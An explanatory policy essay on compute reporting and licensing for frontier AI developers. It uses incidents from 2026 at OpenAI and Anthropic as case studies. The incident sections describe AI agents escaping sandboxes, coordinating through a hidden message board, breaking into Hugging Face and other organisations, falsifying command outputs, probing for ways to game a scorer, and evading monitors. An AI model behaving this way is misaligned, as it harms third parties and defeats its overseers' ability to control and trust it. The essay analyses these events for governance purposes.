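# What compute reporting and licensing do about reckless training runs at known AI developers

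## Training runs, compute thresholds and the three kinds of rule

Governments can use compute reporting and licensing to oversee the companies that train the most capable AI models. Compute reporting requires a company to tell a public authority when it trains a model with more than a set amount of computation, while licensing requires it to get the authority's permission before it starts. The United States introduced a reporting duty by executive order in October 2023, but President Trump revoked the order when he took office in 2025. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places duties on the developers of large models and is still in force.

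Such rules appeal partly because they could reveal hidden projects. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for governing AI through control of its hardware, lists secret runs, along with unsafe and insecure ones, among those that regulation would discourage. A well-known domestic company that files the required reports is a different case, and incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 made it pressing. The authority already knows who the developer is and where to find it, but may not know how it conducts the run. A reckless run is a training run, together with the tests on its models, that a company conducts without the containment, monitoring or checks that the run's known risks call for.

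### From first training to internal testing

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them. In pre-training, the model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and an algorithm changes the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. Developers then fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A "training run" includes all of these stages.

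Reinforcement learning matters for safety because the model takes actions during training. In pre-training, the model predicts text that already exists, and its predictions affect nothing outside the computation. But a model practising programming or searching for security holes has to run commands on real machines, often in many copies at once. If the practice environment has an open internet connection or contains a working password, the model can do harm during training, long before any customer uses it.

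This stage has also grown. Heim and Koessler (2024) reported in *Training Compute Thresholds* that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much computation as pre-training, and about 14% in the largest language-model case they knew of. Two years later, Cursor, which makes programming software, announced in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that the later stages of training had used more computation than pre-training the base model. For the model's successor, Composer 2.5, Cursor puts the share of computation for additional training and reinforcement learning at 85%. Cursor builds on another company's base model, so its ratios may not hold for a company that trains from scratch, but it is no longer safe to assume 1%.

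Alongside training, the company runs evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Some of them use "helpful-only" versions, which haven't been trained to refuse dangerous requests. Staff then use the model inside the company, before or without a public release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch. Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public heard of it.

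Models at this stage often have access to the company's code, training infrastructure and security controls. Delaney and colleagues foresee three kinds of harm: sabotage of the company's own research, misuse by employees (for a cyberattack, say), and unauthorized copying of the model out of the company, by a person or by the model itself. None of these requires the model to be released. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, add that outsiders have little chance of noticing problems. Users, researchers and journalists find a model's faults once it is on sale, but while it stays inside the company, the public learns only what the company chooses to disclose.

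The company uses safeguards to prevent or limit such harm. Examples are an isolated test environment, monitoring and a shutdown procedure. Many companies publish a safety framework, a plan that sets out which safeguards each level of capability requires. A capability threshold is a level at which the plan requires more safeguards.

### What each kind of rule lets an authority do

A reporting rule requires a company to tell an authority about a run, a model or an incident, but not to get the authority's consent. Proposals differ in what the company must report. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* sorts the duties into four groups: notice before a large run, information on physical and digital security, reports on large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and the results of safety tests. A government that receives all four still needs a separate legal power to halt the run.

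A registry is an official list of developers, models or runs above a certain size. An authority can use it to find whom to call and to spot companies that should be listed but aren't. Its other uses depend on what the entries contain. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires developers to register, but as Kwon and Casper point out, the entry identifies the company and not the systems it runs internally.

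A licence is permission that a company must hold before it starts an activity, and that an authority can refuse or withdraw. A permit to train is a licence for a training run. Unlike a run under a reporting rule, which goes ahead if officials do nothing, a run that needs a licence cannot start until the authority approves it. The authority can also attach conditions, such as requiring the company to isolate its test machines, and withdraw the licence if the company breaks them.

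Any of these rules can include an independent verifier, an outside body that checks whether a developer follows its safety framework. They can also all use the same trigger, a compute threshold, which is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. Statutes use such thresholds, sometimes combined with revenue, to define frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. The threshold determines which companies a rule covers, but not whether they have to send a form or wait for consent.

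As of December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union issues licences to train. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compares three regimes with compute thresholds: the American order, now revoked; the European Act, in force; and a British code without statutory force. The European Act requires developers to notify and to assess risks, but not to get permission before training. A "licensed lab" therefore exists only in proposals, of which there are many. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-review article, describes a 2024 American proposal, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, that would have asked developers of smaller models to register and developers of larger ones to submit a safety plan and obtain a permit before training. Some draft international agreements go further. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight drafts, three of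 which would require licensing or monitoring above one compute threshold and ban training runs above a higher one.

### How a company estimates its compute

The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the total used in training measures the size of a run. For a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, a short formula gives a good approximation:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

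The 6 comes from the way training works. To process a token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again, which makes six operations per parameter per token. Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 50 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

That is twelve times the European threshold of 10^25 and slightly above the 10^26 of the former American order.

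The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, accepts both this method and a second one based on the hardware. For the second, the company multiplies the number of chips by the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the average share of that speed achieved. With the Commission's example values for Nvidia's H100 chip (a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, half of it achieved), 50,000 chips need eight weeks to reach 1.2 × 10^26 operations. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, uses the hardware method. The developers estimate that training their larger model took 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, and their count includes 32 chips that only scored answers during each reinforcement-learning stage.

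The estimate can be rough. The European Commission allows an error of 30%, so a company that reports 1.2 × 10^26 may have used anything from about 0.8 to 1.6 × 10^26. The estimate also depends on the company's honesty, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the existing threshold rules rely on self-reported figures with no independent technical check. Neither weakness matters much for a known developer that reports accurately, because its largest models are far above a threshold of 10^25.

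The Commission asks developers to count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and privately generated training data. A developer may leave out evaluations, attempts by its own staff to make the model misbehave, and exploratory experiments that serve only to teach the researchers something. These exclusions make sense in a measure of how capable a model is likely to be, but they also mean that a developer can test a half-trained model in a dangerous way for weeks without adding to the reported total.

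Nor does the final run account for most of what a company does with its chips. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computation in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, they arrive at 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. (These are shares of money, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, so the shares of actual operations may differ.)

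### Two runs, one report

Suppose two companies each train the model in the worked example, with the 50 trillion tokens covering all stages of training. During reinforcement learning, both models learn to find security holes in practice networks. The companies and the details in the table are invented.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 400 billion | 400 billion |
| Training tokens | 50 trillion | 50 trillion |
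| Reported compute | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Practice network | No route to the internet | Open internet connection |
| Monitoring | Staff receive alerts at any hour | Staff read the logs after the run |
| Tests of hacking ability | Every two weeks during training | Once, before release |
| Power to halt | Engineer on duty | Nobody in particular |

A compute report contains only the first three rows. According to the news site PPC Land, an EU notification must give the estimated amount of compute and the method behind the estimate, and A and B would give the same answers for both. Company A uses extra compute for its fortnightly tests, but the Commission's guidelines let it leave that out. An official could not tell from the two notifications which company needs inspecting.

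If the rule also requires developers to report their security measures and test results, as some rules do, officials could begin to see the remaining rows. They would learn about the danger from that extra information, and the compute figure would only determine who has to provide it.

### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly agree with this. Heim and Koessler argue, for practical reasons, that training compute is the best available way to identify models that deserve attention. More computation tends to produce more capable models. The figure is easy to calculate, and a company can estimate it before the run begins. A developer who wants to stay below the threshold has to accept a weaker model. Cloud providers can confirm the amount without seeing trade secrets. And because computation costs money, the burden falls on companies that can afford it. Heim and Koessler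 estimated in 2024 that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million.

Heim and Koessler also say plainly that compute is a crude proxy for risk. Compute correlates with the model's prediction error, the error with capability, and capability with risk, but each of these links is loose. They therefore propose using the threshold as an initial filter. A model that exceeds the threshold gets closer scrutiny through evaluations and risk assessments, and the findings determine which safeguards the developer needs. They do allow some precautions to be based on compute alone, such as strong security around a large run, provided that the developer can drop them later if they prove unnecessary.

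*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that a decision to train or release a model would ideally depend on a risk threshold, a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries have such thresholds. American aviation guidance, for example, holds that a failure which prevents safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Nobody can estimate AI risks nearly that reliably, so the paper recommends capability thresholds as the main trigger for added safeguards, up to and including a pause. Risk thresholds would help to set those capability thresholds. The paper uses compute only as an initial filter to identify models for further examination, and rejects it as a test of whether a risky activity may go ahead.

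On a more sceptical view, compute is too poor a measure even for a filter. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, judged that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less computation than its predecessor GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 did better at many useful tasks. Ansari points to techniques that let a model use more computation when it answers, which can make up for less in training. Specialists' support for compute thresholds is lukewarm. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked 166 experts to rate statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). The average rating was 1.20 for the statement that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses unacceptable risk, 0.68 for using compute to pick out systems for further scrutiny, and only 0.28 for the statement that some thresholds should use compute at all.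 Respondents from companies were less supportive than the rest of using compute to trigger scrutiny, averaging −0.17 against 0.79.

These objections matter most for small developers and for models near the threshold. A run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP is over the European threshold on any estimate, so the filter correctly picks out the company behind it. But compute doesn't distinguish a careful company from a careless one of the same size, so the outcome depends on the scrutiny that follows.

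### From a report to a prevented accident

Between a report and an accident that does not happen, several things have to go right:

1. The authority identifies the developer.
2. Somebody tests the model in time, before the harmful act.
3. The test detects the danger.
4. Someone with the authority to intervene does so.
5. The intervention works: the run really stops, or the added safeguard really holds.

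Risk managers draw such sequences as event trees, a tool that Koessler and colleagues mention among the usual ways of modelling risk. Each step gets a probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have succeeded, and the product is the chance that the whole sequence succeeds. The numbers here are inventions that serve only to show how the arithmetic behaves. Let identification have a probability of 0.95, since the company is well known. Let the chance that a test comes in time and detects the danger be 0.5, for steps 2 and 3 together. Let someone act on the result with probability 0.4, and let the action work with probability 0.8. Then

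0.95 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.15

so the sequence prevents about one accident in seven. Improving one number at a time gives the following:

| Change | Chance of prevention |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15 |
| Identification rises from 0.95 to 1 | 0.16 |
| Timely detection rises from 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Action on the result rises from 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.30 |
| Success of the action rises from 0.8 to 1 | 0.19 |

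For known companies, even a perfect registry raises the product by less than one percentage point, because the authority would very likely have identified them anyway. The same registry could help much more with an obscure developer. If the authority would have had only a 0.1 probability of finding that company, the product starts at 0.016, and raising the probability to 0.95 makes it nearly ten times as large. Much of the disagreement over whether reporting "works" may come from people having different developers in mind.

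The model can understate the effect of reporting because it changes one factor at a time, while a real rule may change several. Heim and Koessler want compute thresholds partly so that companies put proper resources into understanding their own risks, and a company that knows it must file a report might test earlier or more thoroughly. If identification rose to 1 and timely detection to 0.6 as a result, the product would be 0.19. A form that requires test results could plausibly have this effect. A form that requires only a compute figure seems less likely to, since a company can fill it in without running any tests.

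A test that comes too late can also reduce the product to zero. Company B tests for hacking ability once, before release. If its model breaks out of the practice network during reinforcement learning, that test is too late, however good it is. The chance of timely detection for that accident is zero, so the chance of prevention is zero too, even with a complete registry and a regulator ready to act.

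## The 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI got past the controls that should have kept them off the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a copy of a model that works on a task by itself, running commands and reading the results.) Later that month, Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. As with the invented Company B, both companies' test machines could reach the internet, and staff understood the logs too late.

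### Two months of warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives the fullest chronology. On 8 May, during a training run, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task, a spreadsheet exercise that depended on online files when the agent had no internet access. The agent kept trying, and attempted without success to get online through an internal server that supplied software packages. Four days later, in another training run, an agent that lacked a file left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and added their own, so agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating through the server.

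By 26 May, agents had used the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. OpenAI describes no halt at this point. Six weeks later, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents still didn't know that the message board existed.

The trouble spread to evaluations in June, when OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can exploit security weaknesses in software. On 26 June, agents working on these tasks took administrator control of the package server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders correctly traced the activity to ExploitGym agents that were using the server as a message board and as a way through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

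The agents kept their control for another week, until their traffic overloaded the server on 4 July. OpenAI discovered how much the agents had taken over only because of this outage. Staff took the server offline, withdrew the agents' access and blocked the routes they knew about. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July, agents were on the public internet again, and later that day they set up a new message board.

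The agents worked out that Hugging Face might hold material related to their tests. From 10 July, they used leaked credentials and weaknesses in the company's systems to break in. They ran their first commands on one of its production servers on 11 July, and in less than 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They copied four private code repositories and some private data.

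Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did and shut it down by itself, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the commercial AI models its security team first tried to use in the investigation refused to analyse logs full of attack commands. The team switched to a Chinese open-weight model on its own hardware and reconstructed about 17,600 events. Hugging Face had locked the agents out by 13 July, and on 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it.

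OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether the intruder had affected its data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on the company's own systems, where agents had taken control of part of the research infrastructure. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. The two companies compared findings on 20 July and realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the connection on 21 July. By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of the internal research model that had done most of the hacking.

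The alert that led OpenAI to discover what had happened came eleven days after its agents got back onto the internet and six days after the victim locked them out.

### Missing safeguards

To measure how well a model can hack, OpenAI deliberately ran ExploitGym without some safeguards. It turned off the classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests in its products. The agents also lacked the instructions that steer its commercial models and the second model that reviews risky commands. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold, and that the reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. These experiments were preliminary and run by OpenAI itself, but they suggest that the July tests relied heavily on the isolation of the test machines, which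 had already failed twice.

OpenAI had another safeguard but had not extended it to this work. Models of this kind write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitoring program can check that reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI had focused such monitoring on its staff's coding agents, and much less on research runs. It says its present system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI expanded that system after studying the attack.

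Even an earlier alert might not have been enough. Staff let the run continue after the alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach. The sequence from report to prevented accident therefore failed at the decision to intervene, after detection had worked. Staff did intervene on 5 July, but once testing resumed, their repairs kept the agents offline for about a day at most.

The changes to OpenAI's procedures for stopping a run may therefore matter more than the new monitors. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. It is also building a way to end an evaluation automatically when nobody answers the alert. It plans to specify who may pause or terminate a run, which suggests that this was not clear enough in June. In August, an OpenAI speaker said the company was deliberately slowing its research to improve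 security, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

### What the outside investigators examined

OpenAI invited three researchers to study the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public.

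The investigators and OpenAI explain the attack somewhat differently. OpenAI's technical report presents it as an attempt to find the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the required answers, but that they expected an automated scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how this scorer worked. OpenAI had never turned on such a check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting what they already had.

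The two accounts are also hard to reconcile on a second point. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed to falsify records of the agents' actions affected the logs that its scorers and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found falsified command outputs in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, and all of these falsifications appeared to be small trials. The two statements may refer to different logs. The discrepancy matters to an authority that might one day rely on a company's logs as evidence.

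The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the message board, and spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the internal research model, which OpenAI had locked away. Because the transcripts were far too long to read, they left much of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Wijk told The Indian Express that the main problem with this analysis was that it was "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning.

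OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. It chose the period from 26 June to 13 July, and virtually everything the investigators read dates from 7 July or later. That excluded the training runs in May and the takeover of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The seven agreed questions covered:

- the models involved
- the instructions the agents received
- the order of events
- the agents' reasoning
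- any steps they took to hide their actions
- how they worked together
- whether the test itself contributed to the behaviour

Wijk and colleagues agreed not to assess how well the safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went, or whether OpenAI's investigation and repairs were adequate. Their inquiry also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. Buck Shlegeris, head of Redwood Research, said in The Indian Express that the inquiry had arguably missed the most important part, the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

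OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the published text. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from removals marked in the text. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit that they didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced how they wrote and edited the report.

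None of this casts doubt on the investigators' findings about the agents, and OpenAI extended the visit twice when they asked for better data. But whether OpenAI's runs were reckless depends on its safeguards, which the investigators had agreed not to examine. Nearly all the evidence on that question comes from OpenAI. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that state reporting laws arguably did not cover the incident, so the company might not have had to disclose even that much.

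### An open connection at Anthropic

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 23 July it halted all its cybersecurity evaluations and began to review 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found six runs in which models had broken into the systems of three organisations. It informed them on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. The earliest run dated from April, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the firm that had built the tests, had noticed anything before the review. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything either.

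These models didn't have to escape, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic's instructions told them that they were in a simulation without internet access. In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to share its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure. In the last, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

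In July, Anthropic considered these mainly operational failures. The models had tried to do what the test asked, and they arguably had good reason to treat whatever they could reach as part of the exercise. Better checks of the network connections and live monitoring of the logs would have helped find the fault sooner.

Anthropic revised this view in September. It had found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed, which brought the total to seven runs. It had also re-run Mythos 5 from points in the middle of its transcript, adding clearer signs that the systems were real. The model still took offensive actions, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to two faults in the models: biased reasoning, which led them to explain away signs that they were on the real internet, and recklessness in pursuing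 the task. The research model that had stopped may have done so by luck, because it carried on in most re-runs.

The July explanation still holds in part, since Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened on properly isolated machines. But the two causes need different checks. An inspector can find an open connection by examining the machines, but finding a reckless tendency requires testing the model, and Anthropic's own tests before release had not revealed one this severe. Anthropic's new after-the-fact monitors also missed the Mythos 5 case when applied to the old transcripts, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the events as not real. Separate monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught such behaviour reliably.

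All seven runs used tests from the same outside firm. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls this a problem in the supply chain for evaluations. A register of frontier developers would list Anthropic, but probably not a company that builds tests for it.

METR is now investigating these incidents too, on broader terms than it had at OpenAI. Six of its employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They may publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions. Anthropic granted these terms voluntarily, and OpenAI also chose its own.

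### Agents online during training

In September OpenAI published six more reports of what it called "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. On 25 September it added that its agents had used websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and data from the Census Bureau in unexpected ways. According to an Associated Press article on Boston 25 News, OpenAI found no use of the Commission's credentials and no access to non-public information there. Most of the activity it had reviewed was agents looking up public information for routine research tasks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was still reviewing its agents' use of the internet "during training and evaluation".

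An outside group again found an incident that OpenAI had not announced. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried a crude hack on a Department of Education website. The attempt failed, and the department found no effect on its site or databases. Transluce had found traces of such activity on the open web, without access to OpenAI's logs. It also reported suspicious activity on other federal and state websites, but could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI.

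These episodes were much milder than the attack on Hugging Face. They matter here because the internet access under review extended to training, when a model's habits form. OpenAI had already shown in August how training can form a bad habit. When an agent in training solved a task by probing the machines around it, the scoring program often rewarded the result, which reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI found that such probing became more frequent over the course of one training run behind the internal research model, but its researchers measured this only after the attack. Measuring it during the run would have given them a reason to stop the run.

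An earlier case in China involved an agent called ROME, which a team linked to Alibaba described in *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper mainly about its training system. During reinforcement learning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the team's training servers, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*. The agent had tried to mine cryptocurrency and had opened hidden network connections without being told to do either. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* reports that the researchers explained this as a side effect of reinforcement learning.

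ROME was also small. It has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, and for a model of this type the compute formula takes the smaller number. To reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, training would have needed

10^25 ÷ (6 × 3 × 10^9) ≈ 5.6 × 10^14 tokens

or about 560 trillion, eleven times as many as in the worked example of the previous section. The run was almost certainly far below the threshold, so a compute-based rule would have missed it. The cloud provider's firewall did not depend on the size of the model.

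### Training or evaluation

Laws may treat training and evaluation differently, so it matters which events belong to which stage.

| Event | Stage | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents start a message board, May | Training | An internal team, about two weeks later |
| OpenAI agents take over the package server, 26 June | Evaluation | OpenAI's monitoring tool, the next day |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July | Evaluation | Hugging Face |
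| Takeover of OpenAI's research systems, 19 July | Evaluation | OpenAI's monitoring tool, the same day |
| Anthropic's seven runs, from January | Evaluation | Anthropic, in later reviews |
| OpenAI agents on government websites | Under review; the review covers both stages | OpenAI and Transluce |
| ROME | Training | Alibaba Cloud's firewall |

The most harmful events took place in evaluations. Neither a rule limited to training nor the compute figure, which can leave out evaluations, would have covered them. A rule limited to evaluations would not have covered the training that the behaviour came from. The internal research model was in training during the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet, and OpenAI thinks this kind of experience made the model more likely to start a new board in July.

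Regulators already knew both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a registry would have added nothing. Reporting the size of the runs would not have helped either. OpenAI describes its internal research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so a compute report would presumably have shown similar figures for the two. Yet the research model did most of the hacking, though it may also have had more copies running, so the comparison is rough. The research model differed in its training, which made it unusually persistent and taught it to work with other agents, and a total in FLOP does not show that difference.

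A form with questions about safeguards would have come closer, but the answers could have been wrong. If an official had asked in June whether the security tests ran without internet access, Anthropic would have answered yes in good faith. An inspector could have found the fault at once by trying to open a public website from one of the test machines. At OpenAI, the official would have had to ask the team that saw agents online in May.

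## The US reporting rule of 2023 to 2025

For about a year, the United States required large AI developers only to report information to the government. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies training the largest models, and the department sent its first questionnaire in January 2024. The requirement ended when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

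### What companies had to report

The order applied to "dual-use foundation models", meaning broad models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could do well at tasks dangerous to national security, such as helping amateurs make weapons or carrying out powerful cyberattacks. Nobody can be sure before training that a model will have such abilities, so the order used compute as the criterion until Commerce defined a better one. The Federal Register text (2023) sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

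Owners of large computing clusters had to report too, whether or not they were training anything. The order set this threshold at a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second, for machines in a single data centre with a fast network between them. At the speed of the H100 chip used in the earlier calculation, that takes about 101,000 chips. Running at half its peak, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in

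10^26 ÷ (0.5 × 10^20) = 2 × 10^6 seconds

or about 23 days. A company with only 50,000 of these chips would not have had to report its cluster, but after seven weeks its run would have passed the threshold for models.

A developer above the threshold, or one that showed an intent to build such a model, had to tell the government about:

- its current and planned training, and how it protected the training process from attack
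- who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how the company protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave or reveal dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response

These tests covered biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and the possibility that a model could copy itself.

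The rule's legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information about industries that matter to national defence. The Commerce Department had used this power for decades to survey industries from textiles to semiconductors. At a U.S. House hearing, a member objected that the order relied on emergency powers to regulate AI in a way Congress had never authorised. The power was also due to expire in September 2025 unless Congress renewed it.

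The Act also lets the president inspect a company's premises and take sworn testimony where needed to enforce or administer the Act, but section 4.2 of the order provided only for reports.

### What the order left out

The order required companies to report test results but did not require them to run any tests. A company that tested thoroughly might have had alarming results to report, while one that ran no tests had nothing to report. The order directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidelines for red-team tests, but developers were free to ignore them. Two companies could therefore both report that they had tested a model's hacking ability when one had spent an afternoon on it and the other a month.

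Nor could officials delay a run under section 4.2, however alarming the answers.

The security questions also concerned a different danger from the one that materialised in 2026, when models at OpenAI and Anthropic got out. Companies had to describe how they protected training and weights against "sophisticated threats", which in practice means spies, thieves and saboteurs. A company could have described its defences against such intruders thoroughly without mentioning whether its test machines could reach the internet.

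### What Commerce received

On 26 January 2024, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop models of this kind. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) presented the survey as one of the order's completed tasks. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, had said the department would review the safety data, but according to *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*, a news report from that month, she did not say what the government might do with it.

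The official record contains little about what companies reported. Rozman-Kendler (2024), in *Statement of Thea D. Rozman-Kendler*, told a House subcommittee in May that the survey was still in progress and that its data would inform safety and security standards. She was the assistant secretary responsible for this work, but her July testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *Statement of Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2024), does not mention the survey. The clearest confirmation that companies filed anything is the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). It states that developers had notified the department of their red-team results, plans to train powerful models and large clusters, but does not name the companies or give the number of filings.

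No published official document describes a case in which Commerce questioned a company's tests, asked for another safeguard or tried to influence a run because of a filing. Officials may have done so in private, since the Defense Production Act forbids them to publish survey answers unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. The government began testing new models in 2024 through its AI Safety Institute, but it did so under agreements that two developers had signed with the institute.

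An older survey suggests how such information usually takes effect. In 2010, Commerce published an assessment of counterfeit electronics that found weaknesses in how industry and government bought and tested parts. According to Rozman-Kendler, it eventually led to Senate hearings and changes in the law. That is a good result for an industry survey, but the same process would probably be too slow to affect a training run in progress, which may last only eight weeks.

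### The proposal for quarterly reports

In September 2024, Commerce proposed to make the survey a regular requirement. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security had run the January questionnaire, which its *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) calls a pilot. Under the draft rule in the Federal Register (2024), a company would notify the bureau every quarter if it was carrying out a run of more than 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. The bureau would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. It would then have 14 days to correct incomplete answers and seven days to answer follow-up questions.

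The draft defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, so it included reinforcement learning. The bureau could also ask about safety and reliability in general, which might have included questions about the isolation of test machines. The bureau expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies, because all or virtually all models then in use fell below the threshold. The estimated paperwork was 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours for each of 15 companies. That is roughly two months of one person's work, which is little compared with the cost of a run of this size. SIIA (2024), a trade association for the software industry, nevertheless wanted a shorter survey. It also pointed out that developers count training compute in different ways, so the figures would need a common method.

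For a known developer, the rule's timetable was a bigger weakness than its arithmetic. Suppose the rule had been in force in 2026, OpenAI's runs had exceeded the threshold, and officials had sent their questions the day each notice arrived.

| Date in 2026 | At OpenAI | Under the draft rule |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April | | Notice of runs planned up to 15 October |
| 8 May | An agent in training tries to get online | |
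| 15 May | | Last day for answers to the April questions |
| About 26 May | Staff see agents on the internet | |
| 27 June | Monitoring tool raises an alert; the run continues | |
| 10–13 July | Attack on Hugging Face | |
| 15 July | | Next notice |
| 14 August | | Last day for answers to the July questions |
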